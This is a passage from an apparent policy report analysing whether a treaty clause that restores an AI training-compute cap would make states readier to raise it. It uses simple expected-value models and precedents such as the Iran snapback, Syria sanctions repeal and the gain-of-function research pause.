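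The parties could go further and suspend the right to leave while a restored limit is in force. Similarly, under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is involved in an armed conflict when its notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the conflict ends. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, however, and two AI powers might be just as reluctant. They would be more likely to accept a suspension with a maximum length of perhaps a year.

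The treaty could also omit a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. But the convention makes a narrow exception for fundamental changes in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and a government could surely find one to cite. A slow, lawful exit seems safer than none, because a state that can't leave openly has more reason to cheat in secret or expel inspectors.

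Access to chips could depend on membership. Under the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It*, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to anyone outside the treaty. A departing state would have twelve months to hand over or disable every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents. These terms would strongly deter a country that imports its chips from leaving. They would be a weaker deterrent for the two leading states, which could keep the chips they had and try to make more.

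Expiring chip licences that both states have to sign would help, because the remaining state could refuse to renew them and the departing state's chips would stop within a day or so. The departing state would then need to defeat the licence locks or manufacture chips without them. The notice period should be long enough to detect either effort, which is another reason to prefer twelve months to four.

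Some duties could also outlast membership. A former member might have to keep the weights of its large models secure and unpublished and admit inspectors for another year. The draft treaty goes much further by leaving a former member open to sabotage or military attack if it develops superintelligence. Against a nuclear power, that threat would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous to carry out.

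North Korea's case suggests that the milder duties could weaken quickly. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but they did not make North Korea give up its weapons, and a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of the sanctions in March 2024. A former member of an AI agreement could also refuse to let inspectors in. The obligations most likely to survive its exit are those that other states can enforce from abroad, by withholding chips, licence signatures and access to their markets.

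## Why a credible return could make states readier to lift limits, and when it would not

If a member can withdraw quickly and keep its chips, the other members can't count on getting the old cap back, and they may refuse to raise it. In the running example, suppose one of the two states is cautious and the other is eager to train. The cautious state doesn't know whether runs of 10^26 FLOP will produce dangerous models. If raising the cap were permanent, the cautious state would want to be nearly certain that they wouldn't before agreeing. If it could get the old cap back within days, a mistake would do it much less harm, so it could reasonably agree on weaker evidence. The eager state might then start its larger runs years earlier.

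### The value of keeping a choice open

The economic theory behind this argument began with decisions about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner choosing whether to preserve or develop land without knowing how much people would value the wilderness later. The owner can preserve the land now and still develop it after learning more, but can't bring the wilderness back after developing it. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even to an owner who doesn't mind risk.

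Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and the decision-maker would learn something by waiting.

The theory supports caution about raising a training cap as long as doing so is irreversible. A working snapback makes the decision partly reversible, which weakens the reason to wait. Some of that reason remains, because restoring the old cap would not recover stolen weights or undo an attack that had already happened.

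### A simple model of the decision

Suppose the cautious state estimates five quantities:

- p, the chance that raising the cap leads to a serious problem
- B, the benefit of raising it if no serious problem occurs
- D, the loss from a serious problem if the old cap does not return
- d, the irreversible loss, which remains even if the old cap returns
- r, the chance that the snapback works when there is a serious problem

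The state should agree to raise the cap if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p)B > p[rd + (1 − r)D]

Suppose a state gains 10 if lifting the limit goes well. If it goes badly, the state loses 100, or 20 if a snapback works. With a 15% chance of it going badly, the expected benefit is 8.5. Without a snapback the expected loss is 15, so the state refuses. The expected loss falls as the snapback becomes more likely to work, and the state agrees once that likelihood exceeds about 54%, so a snapback that worked only 60% of the time would be enough to change its decision.

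If d is 60, however, even a perfect snapback leaves an expected loss of 9. The state should then refuse to lift the limit, whatever the clause's terms, unless the risk falls or the benefit grows.

These numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary, but the 15% matches the risk of catastrophe that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns to racing towards superintelligence. That estimate is based partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Raising a cap to 10^26 FLOP is a smaller step, so its risk could well be lower.

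Rearranging the condition gives the highest risk that the state should accept:

highest acceptable p = B ÷ [B + rd + (1 − r)D]

| Chance that the snapback works | Highest acceptable p when d = 20 | Highest acceptable p when d = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| 0.9 | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 14.3% |

A perfect snapback more than triples the risk that the state can accept when most of the harm is reversible, but adds only about five percentage points when most of it is irreversible. Starting from r = 0.6 and d = 60, securing model weights well enough to cut d to 20 would help agreement more than making the snapback perfect.

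Who can invoke the clause also has a large effect on r. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a test catches 80% of real dangers, and that each of the two states independently fails to act on 30% of the dangers it catches. If either state can invoke the clause alone, at least one will act on a real danger about 73% of the time. The halt itself then has to succeed about three times in four for r to reach 0.54. If both states must agree, they will act only 39% of the time, so r cannot reach 0.54 and the cautious state should refuse however reliable the off switches are.

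The irreversible loss also depends on how long the danger lasts before anyone acts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the loss of human control over AI as a monthly risk and points out that a late pause cannot undo what happened before it began. If that risk were 1% a month, even a flawless snapback in month 24 of the running example would come too late to prevent catastrophe about 21% of the time.

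### Raising the cap now or waiting to learn more

The model compares raising the cap now with never raising it, but the cautious state could also wait a year to see whether research settles the question. Suppose the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 8, and the snapback works 90% of the time. With p still at 15% and d at 20, raising the cap now has an expected value of 4.3.

If a year of research were certain to show whether the larger models were dangerous, waiting would be worth 6.8, because the state would raise the cap only if it was safe. If the state learned nothing in that year, it could still raise the cap afterwards, but that would be worth only 2.6. Waiting is therefore better than raising the cap now with a snapback if the research has more than about a 40% chance of settling the question. Without a snapback, the state would not raise the cap now, so even a small chance of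 learning something would make waiting worthwhile.

Economists disagree about how much people can learn by waiting. Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators learn about harms from real use, this generally favours faster adoption. The argument is stronger if society can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to assess without real use. A snapback would strengthen the case for learning this way, but only for harms that appear while governments can still respond, which might not include losing control of an AI system.

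*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. In its model, the regulator doesn't know exactly what a company has learnt or wants, and nobody can reverse the technology's growth. The policy with the best worst-case result is an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and changes as evidence arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) likewise finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time.

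These results support raising the cap in steps more directly than they support a snapback, since Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can stop further growth but can't undo it. The two policies would work well together, because first raising the cap to 10^25 FLOP would probably reduce the irreversible loss the states risk while they find out whether the snapback works.

### False confidence

Critics can object that a snapback makes states willing to accept more risk when raising the cap, so they will raise it too soon. Suppose the cautious state believes the snapback works 90% of the time, but it actually works only 30% of the time. With d at 20, the state will accept a risk of up to about 26%, when it should accept no more than about 12%.

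If the risk is 20%, the state expects a net gain of 2.4 from raising the cap but actually faces a net loss of 7.2. Without any clause, it would have kept the old cap and lost nothing. The weak snapback reduces the harm somewhat, because raising the cap with no snapback would bring an expected loss of 12, but the state would never have knowingly done that.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's warning that the chance to decide again later is not always a real option. A real option also requires a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision about whether to use the right. A snapback that a rival can veto does not give a state a credible right to act, and one that follows the release of a dangerous model's weights does not limit the loss. A government whose economy has come to depend on the larger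 models may no longer have a meaningful decision to make.

States could easily overestimate r because they would test the clause in calm conditions, but the relevant rate is how often it works after a serious problem, when companies may be fighting the order and the armed forces may be using the models. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator may lose the incentive to carry out its policy as the technology grows.

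A period without incidents can add to the false confidence. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters makes people increasingly optimistic that it is safe. Suppose a state initially estimates a 15% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, a year without one should lower the estimate to about 8%. If that chance were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 14%. A state that treated the year as proof of safety might cut the inspectors' budget and make the snapback less reliable.

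Defenders of the clause can reply that it is meant to let states lift limits at a higher risk. If r, the probability that the snapback works, is 90%, a state that refuses at a 15% risk gives up an expected gain of 4.3. The mistake is to misjudge r, and the state can guard against that by using the lowest plausible figure. If its experts put r between 0.3 and 0.9, it should accept a risk of no more than about 12%.

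Unannounced drills would also help. If companies obeyed halt orders only 74% of the time, they would have about a 5% chance of obeying ten in a row. But drills can't show whether a government would give the order in a real crisis, and everyone who wants the higher cap has a reason to exaggerate how well the snapback would work. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust optimistic estimates of r, but not to reject every snapback.

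### What the eager state gives up

The eager state gets its larger training runs sooner. In exchange, it accepts that its rival might bring the old cap back without good reason. Let w be the chance of such a wrongful return when there is no serious problem, and W its cost. The condition for raising the cap becomes:

(1 − p)(B − wW) > p[rd + (1 − r)D]

W includes the lost benefit of the larger runs and the money that companies have sunk into data centres for them. It also includes anything the rival gains by threatening to invoke the clause, for instance during a trade dispute. The eager state could make the same threat against its rival, which partly offsets the rival's advantage.

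Suppose the eager state puts the risk of a serious problem at only 5% and expects the snapback to work 60% of the time. The other values stay the same, with d at 20:

| Expected misuse | w | W | Value of raising the cap with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.06 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Fairly likely | 0.3 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Likely and more costly | 0.5 | 15 | −0.2 |

Raising the cap with no clause would be worth 4.5 to this state. If the clause is rarely misused, the state should want it for its own protection, because dangerous models could harm it too. If misuse is fairly likely, the state would rather have no clause, but should accept one to get the cautious state's consent. If misuse is likely and would do more harm, the state is better off keeping the old cap.

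The 6% comes from the earlier assumption that one rival has a 3% chance of misusing the clause each year. Adding the same loss to the cautious state's calculation raises the r it needs from 0.54 to 0.59. Rules that make the clause easier to invoke tend to raise both r and w, so the states face a trade-off.

The risk of a wrongful return could do harm even if none ever happened. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* explains that a company considering an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should generally want more than a small expected profit before it commits. A company that might lose the right to train on a new cluster could therefore postpone building it, which would reduce B. Compensation for wrongful returns would limit the problem, as would data centres that could switch profitably to running existing models.

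### Who gains when the old cap freezes the lead

How much each state fears the old cap also depends on who is ahead when it returns. If the leader has completed several runs of 10^26 FLOP by then and the follower has completed none, the leader usually keeps its models and the follower can't train its own.

This freeze helps the leader if the follower was catching up and helps the follower if the leader was pulling away, so either could have a selfish reason to invoke the clause. A leader worried about its lead would gain most by invoking it just after finishing a large run and before the follower finished one.

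A full halt would preserve the leader's advantage in ability but not its security. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed.

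If the leader and the follower both stop training, the gap between them stays the same. But because computing capacity keeps growing, a follower that began cheating one year into the halt could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years could catch up in 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated from the start of the halt. A leader would therefore have good reason to want limits on new chips as well as on training.

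The states could soften the freeze by letting the follower finish its own large runs, but those runs might produce more of the dangerous models that led to the snapback. They could instead give the follower access to the leader's models, if those were safe. That would help the follower's businesses, but its government would probably not trust a rival's model with military work.

The two states would settle such questions more easily before training resumed, when neither could be sure of leading 24 months later. Once one was clearly ahead, each would know which rule suited it.

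### Whether flexibility makes agreement easier

Research on treaties gives some support to the view that a snapback would help states agree. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study escape clauses, which let a country suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement. Governments can't predict when a domestic industry will demand protection, but an escape clause lets them open their markets knowing they can close them temporarily if the pressure becomes too strong. Rosendorff and Milner argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses.

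A cautious state makes a concession when it agrees to raise the training cap, and the snapback gives it a way to restore the cap. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer similarly compares flexible terms to insurance policies that can attract reluctant states.

An end date can provide insurance too. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change the benefits of an agreement. In a random sample of agreements, end dates were more common where uncertainty was greater and states were more averse to risk, and less common where such terms were burdensome. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reports that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a limited duration. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues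 that existing laws and institutions also influence how long states choose to make their agreements last.

The comparison with a snapback is imperfect because escape clauses and end dates release a state from its obligations, while a snapback imposes obligations on both that state and its rival. A country that raises a tariff hurts foreign exporters, but they can keep producing and sell elsewhere. A state that invokes a snapback stops its rival's largest training runs. The research shows that states value a way to reverse their own concessions, but it does not show that their rivals would accept a clause that restricts them too. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clause.

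In their model, a state must also accept a penalty for using the clause. If the penalty is too small, states use the clause constantly, and if it is too large, they abandon the agreement under severe pressure. In the cautious state's example, a working snapback reduces the loss from a serious problem from 100 to 20. A penalty of 5 would hardly discourage the state from invoking the clause in that case, but it would deter a false notice that gained the state only 3 in a trade dispute. No outside body has to enforce the penalty, because a state that wants cooperation to continue has a reason to accept it openly.

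*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives a reason to expect the opposite effect on negotiations. States must first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. Enforcement is easier when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But better terms are also worth more when they will last, so each state has a stronger incentive to hold out for them.

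Suppose a lower restored cap would be worth $1 billion a year to one state, which could secure it by delaying the agreement at a cost of $3 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if the lower cap will matter for ten years, but not if it will matter for only two.

Fearon finds this pattern in the first SALT negotiations. Satellites had made it possible to check compliance, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. Negotiators of a snapback clause could argue just as hard over the restored cap, the yearly adjustment for better training methods and who signs the chip licences.

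Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause makes an agreement's original division of gains less permanent, so states have less reason to fight over it. A snapback would likewise make the terms of the higher cap less permanent. But if the restored limit could last indefinitely, its terms would become the permanent ones, and states would bargain hard over those instead. A snapback therefore seems most likely to help states agree if the restored limit has a clear way to end and the parties can revise its terms.

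### Whether a major power would accept the clause and obey it

Sceptics can object that no major power would let a rival halt its most valuable research, and that a power that signed such a clause would ignore it when a rival invoked it. If they are right, r is close to zero, and the cautious state should accept a risk of no more than about 9%, the same as without a clause.

The clause doesn't need certain obedience, though. In the main example, the cautious state needs it to work only a little more than half the time. The other state might also obey out of self-interest, because dangerous models threaten it too. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a follower that can each pause or race, and they find four possible situations:

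- In "safe harmony", both states prefer to pause.
- In "trust", both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will race.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.
- In "preemption", both states race, even if they know that it may end in disaster.

A snapback would help most in the trust situation, because both states would know when to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had stopped. It would add little in safe harmony and would probably fail in preemption. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

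In the model, pausing appeals more to states the worse they think a loss of control would be. If a hazard trigger had just exposed a dangerous AI system, both governments might be more willing to stop than they were when they signed. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would ever obey a restored limit. It is less convincing if the evidence is ambiguous, or if one state broke the rules and its AI systems seem harmless.

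Finke points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections by an international body with an unprecedented level of control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, only states without nuclear weapons are obliged to accept such inspections. The precedent shows that fear can change what governments accept, but it is weaker evidence of what the two strongest powers would accept.

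States would also have to keep a restored halt in place. In Gan's example, committing both countries to the same verified safety research extends the longest pause they can sustain from 18.9 months to 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the shared research, extends it to 31.8 months, but doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Even when cooperation would benefit both countries, they may still race if each expects the other to.

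The cautious state can learn about r from which controls its rival accepts during the negotiations. If the rival accepts chip licences that need both states' signatures, disobeying a snapback becomes harder, and the cautious state can reasonably accept more risk. If the rival rejects every control it couldn't override, the cautious state should assume the clause will probably fail and insist on much stronger evidence of safety before raising the cap.

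## What past agreements show about return clauses and willingness to lift limits

If governments are more willing to lift a restriction when they can reliably restore it, some past negotiations should show this. The best evidence would be a deal that stalled until someone added a return clause, or negotiators who said beforehand that they would lift a restriction only if the deal included one. The real cases are less clear, and most concern sanctions or tariffs that one country places on another, whereas a training cap would bind both leading states.

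### What negotiators said about the Iran snapback

American and European negotiators wanted the Iran deal to include a snapback that would make any easing of UN sanctions automatically reversible, The Moscow Times reported in May 2015. The deal was still in doubt, and the deadline for the talks was about eight weeks away. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, promised that sanctions could return without Russia's or China's vote.

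Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, opposed this. "There can be no automaticity, none whatsoever," he told Bloomberg, according to The Algemeiner's *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions 'Snap-Back' Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*. Russia, China and Iran also wanted assurance that the United States could not restore sanctions by itself if Republicans won the 2016 presidential election. But the final text let a single participant bring the sanctions back.

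These early statements are fairly good evidence that Western governments valued the clause. The governments insisted on it despite open Russian opposition, even though dropping it would have removed one of the main obstacles to a deal.

Statements made after the deal of 14 July 2015 are weaker evidence, because American officials were by then defending it before Congress. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015), an official described the snapback as "maximizing the chances of successful implementation", which concerns Iran's compliance rather than what had made agreement possible. Lew assured senators in *Testimony of Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew* that no country or group of countries could prevent the UN sanctions from returning, and Obama (2015) said in *Address on Iran at American University* that "America can trigger snapback on our own."

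President Obama's main argument for the deal, however, was that the sanctions would unravel if Congress rejected it (White House, *Press Conference by the President*, 2015). Other countries had given up billions of dollars in trade to support the sanctions because they wanted a nuclear agreement. If Obama believed this, he might have accepted a deal with a weaker snapback, because he would have expected to lose much of the pressure on Iran without a deal.

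Several critics in Congress thought the snapback was already too weak. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016), chairman Richard Shelby doubted that it would work except in the most extreme cases. He said many people saw the arrangement as a "license to cheat" by small amounts. In a statement printed in The Washington Times (2015), Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, similarly argued that the United States could restore all the sanctions alone but would need other countries' help to restore only some of them. Those countries, he said, might not comply with a full return that they considered too severe.

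Schumer voted against the deal despite its snapback clause, although Harry Reid, the Senate's top Democrat, supported it (Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Iran Deal*). On 10 September, every Senate Republican and four Democrats voted to advance a resolution against the deal, but their 58 votes were two short of the 60 needed. The clause may have reassured some of the other Democrats, but party loyalty explains most of the result.

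Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether the threat of a snapback would grow or fade over time. Obama expected Iran to have more reason to avoid a snapback as its economy recovered. Mark Dubowitz, a prominent critic of the deal, told NPR (2015) that it would be very difficult to persuade European companies to leave Iran a second time. Both could be right, since trade gives the restricted country more to lose but also gives its partners more reason not to reimpose sanctions.

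### What Russia and Iran said ten years later

After the Europeans used the snapback in 2025, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and Iran's foreign minister at the time of the deal, Mohammad Javad Zarif, argued over who was to blame. Lavrov said Iran had accepted the clause only because it was confident it would never break the deal (Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions* (2025)). Two weeks later, he called the clause a "legal trap". Russia had been surprised that Iran agreed to it but had no grounds to object, according to Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025).

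Zarif replied that the snapback had replaced a far worse proposal from Russia and France (Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025)). Under that proposal, the Security Council would have suspended its sanctions for only six months at a time. Zarif said US Secretary of State John Kerry had presented the idea to him and attributed it to Lavrov, according to The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025).

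Lavrov and Zarif were both protecting their reputations, and hardliners in Iran had long attacked Zarif for accepting the clause. Lavrov's surprise is at least consistent with Churkin's objection in 2015. The story of the six-month plan depends on Zarif's word. Zarif also said that the final mechanism stopped any single country from using a veto to block or extend the sanctions. This is only partly true, because a single country could still force the sanctions to return, even though it could not block their return.

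If Zarif's account is accurate, the negotiators were choosing between six-month suspensions and a snapback, either of which would have made relief reversible. The suspensions would have needed 19 renewals over ten years, and a permanent member could presumably have vetoed any of them. Iran would have preferred the snapback because relief would then continue until somebody complained.

Western governments expected the sanctions coalition to weaken, so they would probably have sought a deal even without a return clause. But they would have been much less willing to end all six UN resolutions at once. They might have lifted the UN sanctions in small steps, or kept most of them until Iran had complied for years. Iran had come to the talks for sanctions relief and might have refused such terms.

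### Syria and the cost to investors

In 2025, the US Congress considered a return clause for sanctions on Syria and decided against a binding one. The 2019 Caesar Act imposed sanctions on foreigners who gave significant support to the Syrian government. Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024, and the United States then eased its sanctions in stages, including a 180-day suspension of the Caesar Act sanctions (Curtis, 2025).

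Some lawmakers wanted to keep the sanctions on Syria in law and make relief depend on benchmarks for its new government, Jewish Insider reported. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, pressed for a permanent repeal to reassure investors, according to Just Security. The Middle East Institute published the same argument from an American point of view: people had celebrated the temporary suspensions in the streets, but long-term investors would need assurance that the sanctions would be fully lifted.

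The arithmetic supports their concern. An investor planning a ten-year project under 180-day suspensions would need about 19 renewals. If each had a 95% chance of going ahead, relief would have about a 38% chance of lasting all ten years. With a snapback that had a 1% chance of being invoked each year, that figure would be about 90%. The investor might accept the second risk but would need a very high return to accept the first.

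By November, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had agreed to a full repeal. An accompanying non-binding provision urged the administration to reimpose sanctions if Syria failed to meet certain human rights conditions (Jewish Insider's *Syria sanctions repeal on track to pass in 2026 defense bill* (2025)). The repeal became law on 18 December as part of the annual defence bill. The Syrian Emergency Task Force, which had campaigned for it, welcomed the absence of "snapback" provisions (*U.S. Senate Passes NDAA, Indefinitely Repealing Caesar Act Without Conditions* (2025)).

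Congress therefore gave up a return clause partly because it would have made the relief less valuable. That drawback is real, but nobody has measured it. The Belfer Center (2026) pointed out that repeal reduced the legal risk for banks and companies but did not make business resume automatically. Syria's sectarian violence would also have kept many investors away, regardless of the law.

Syria had little to bargain with, so it would probably have accepted a binding snapback if Congress had insisted on one. The United States could also do without one, since it can impose new sanctions on Syria whenever Congress or the president chooses. In the running example, neither state could restore a cap on the other's companies on its own.

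### Car tariffs and the Hanoi summit

The free trade agreement the United States and South Korea signed in 2007 contained a snapback on cars. If an arbitration panel found that one country had broken its commitments on cars and materially harmed the other's sales, the other could restore its ordinary tariff on passenger cars. The US tariff was 2.5%, or $500 on a $20,000 car.

American negotiators wanted the snapback clause because Korean companies sold hundreds of thousands of cars a year in the United States, while American companies sold only a few thousand in Korea and blamed Korean regulations. Korean opponents of the agreement listed the snapback among its "toxic clauses". Ford, Chrysler and the main American car workers' union opposed the agreement despite the clause, and it stalled in Washington for more than three years.

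In December 2010, the two governments changed the terms so that the United States would keep its 2.5% tariff for several years instead of removing it at once on most cars. Ford and the union then supported the agreement, and Congress approved it in October 2011. The snapback had been in the text since 2007, so it can't explain the new support. American car companies apparently cared more about keeping the tariff than about a right to bring it back after winning a dispute. The agreement would probably have passed in 2011 without the snapback.

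The clause also didn't prevent tariffs from returning by other means. In April 2025, the United States put a 25% tariff on imported cars, including Korean ones, on national security grounds, without going to an arbitration panel. The new tariff was ten times the tariff the snapback would have restored. A return clause gives the restricted side little assurance if the other side can impose restrictions without using the clause.

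At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted the main economic sanctions in five Security Council resolutions. The talks ended without a deal. Two weeks later, North Korea's vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, said that President Trump had been open to lifting sanctions, provided they could be reimposed if North Korea resumed nuclear activity. She blamed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the national security adviser, John Bolton, for obstructing an agreement, according to South Korean press reports.

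Choe had an obvious reason to blame Trump's advisers rather than Trump. Even if her account is accurate, a snapback could not have settled the main dispute, which was how much of its nuclear programme North Korea would give up. Trump also could not have promised the return of UN sanctions by himself, because the Security Council would have had to adopt something like the Iran clause, with the consent of Russia and China.

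### Pathogen research without a return clause

The American government has lifted and restored limits on risky pathogen research without a return clause. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the government ended the pause and introduced a review of individual proposals.

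Scientists who considered the research too dangerous wanted lasting limits, while many virologists argued that the pause was blocking useful work on vaccines and surveillance. Neither group made a return clause a central demand. Officials did not need a return clause to feel safe lifting the pause, because they could cut off funding again at any time.

They took more than seven years to use that power. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. He gave his science office 120 days to revise the policy, and it missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, halted dozens of projects, and researchers complained that the definition of such research was too vague.

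A return clause might not have brought the limits back any sooner. The COVID-19 pandemic began two years after the pause ended, but investigators still disagree about whether it started in a laboratory, so a clause that required proof of a research accident would not have taken effect. If reasonable suspicion had been enough, the clause could have taken effect in 2020, and the government would have had to stop some of its virus research during a pandemic.

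The case also shows how little a domestic limit can cover. The pause applied only to American government funding, so laboratories with other money could continue. If American officials had needed China's consent to reinstate the pause, they would surely have thought harder about how to do so before lifting it in 2017.

### What treaty statistics can and cannot show

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so large samples of treaties should help. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* uses a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty collection. Researchers coded the terms of each agreement, and Koremenos tested whether particular terms were more common where states faced particular problems, such as uncertainty about the future. End dates, for example, were linked to uncertainty, which suggests that states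 choose flexible terms for a reason.

Finke cites a 2010 study of withdrawal terms by Koremenos and Allison Nau as a full discussion of how the right to leave can encourage states to join. In the study's data on 86 agreements, roughly seven in ten make a departing state wait at least four months. States evidently accept some delay in exchange for the right to leave.

None of this measures whether a flexible term caused an agreement, because states choose the terms while deciding whether to sign, and a treaty collection leaves out the negotiations that failed. Suppose states attempt 100 easy agreements and 100 hard ones. Without a return clause, 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones would succeed. States add the clause only to the hard ones, which raises their success rate to 40%. Attempts with the clause then succeed half as often as those without it, even though the clause doubled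 the success rate of the hard ones.

In that case, talks with a clause succeed half as often as talks without one, even though the clause produced 20 extra agreements. Somebody who studied only the 120 signed agreements could not see this, or tell whether all, some or none of the 40 with a clause would have been signed without it. Statistical controls for difficulty would help, but the causes of difficulty, such as private mistrust between leaders, seldom appear in a treaty's text.

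To isolate the clause's effect, researchers would need talks in which negotiators added or removed it without changing the other terms. In the Korean agreement, the closest case, the clause stayed but the other terms changed.

### From sanctions relief to limits on both sides

Across the cases, the demand for a return clause seems to depend on whether the side lifting the restriction could restore it alone:

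| Case | Could that side restore it alone? | Return clause | Did the clause help to get the restriction lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2015 | American sanctions yes, UN sanctions no | Yes | Probably, for the UN sanctions |
| Syria, 2025 | Yes | Only a nonbinding call | The restriction ended without a binding clause |
| US–Korea cars, 2007–2011 | Not within the agreement | Yes | Probably not much |
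| North Korea, 2019 | American sanctions yes, UN sanctions no | Reportedly discussed | No, the talks failed |
| Pathogen research, 2017 | Yes | No | The restriction ended without a clause |

The evidence on sanctions relief, which comes mainly from one negotiation, suggests that a government that would need its rivals' consent to restore a restriction will press hard for a return clause, and will probably lift more of the restriction if it gets one. The evidence is much weaker on whether a clause can save talks that are failing over something else.

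Two AI powers would resemble the Western governments of 2015 in that neither could restore a joint cap alone. A cautious state would therefore have good reason to demand a snapback before agreeing to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

It is much less certain that its rival would accept. Iran was under heavy economic pressure when it accepted the clause. Russia objected at first, then went along with a mechanism that would not restrict its own nuclear programme. In an AI agreement, each power could trigger the clause, as America could, but could also have it triggered against it, as Iran could. The Syrian argument would apply to both sides, since companies in both countries would hesitate to build data centres that a rival could leave half idle by restoring the limits.

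No two great powers appear to have agreed to a snapback that would restore a limit on both of them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, by contrast, let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their warship limits if a country not bound by those limits built enough to threaten them. Great powers have been more willing to accept clauses that lift limits than ones that restore them.

There is almost no evidence from AI. No governments have negotiated over raising a training cap, so none has shown how much it would concede for a snapback. Pauses by individual companies don't provide this evidence either. OpenAI, for example, could restart its training run in August 2026 knowing that it could stop again without asking a foreign government.

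Researchers could start with an experiment that gives officials and policy experts the same draft agreement, except that only half the copies include a working snapback, and asks each person whether their government should raise the cap. If the clause increased support from 40% to 50%, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could recruit that many policy experts, but not that many negotiators, since only a few dozen people would actually negotiate the agreement.

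Simulated negotiations would be more realistic. Teams playing the two states could bargain over who may invoke the clause and what it restores, and researchers could repeat the exercise with the snapback ruled out. Such games would show whether the clause speeds up agreement or becomes another point of dispute. But they would be a poor guide to whether a real government would shut down its own companies' training runs, because the players would have nothing comparable to lose.
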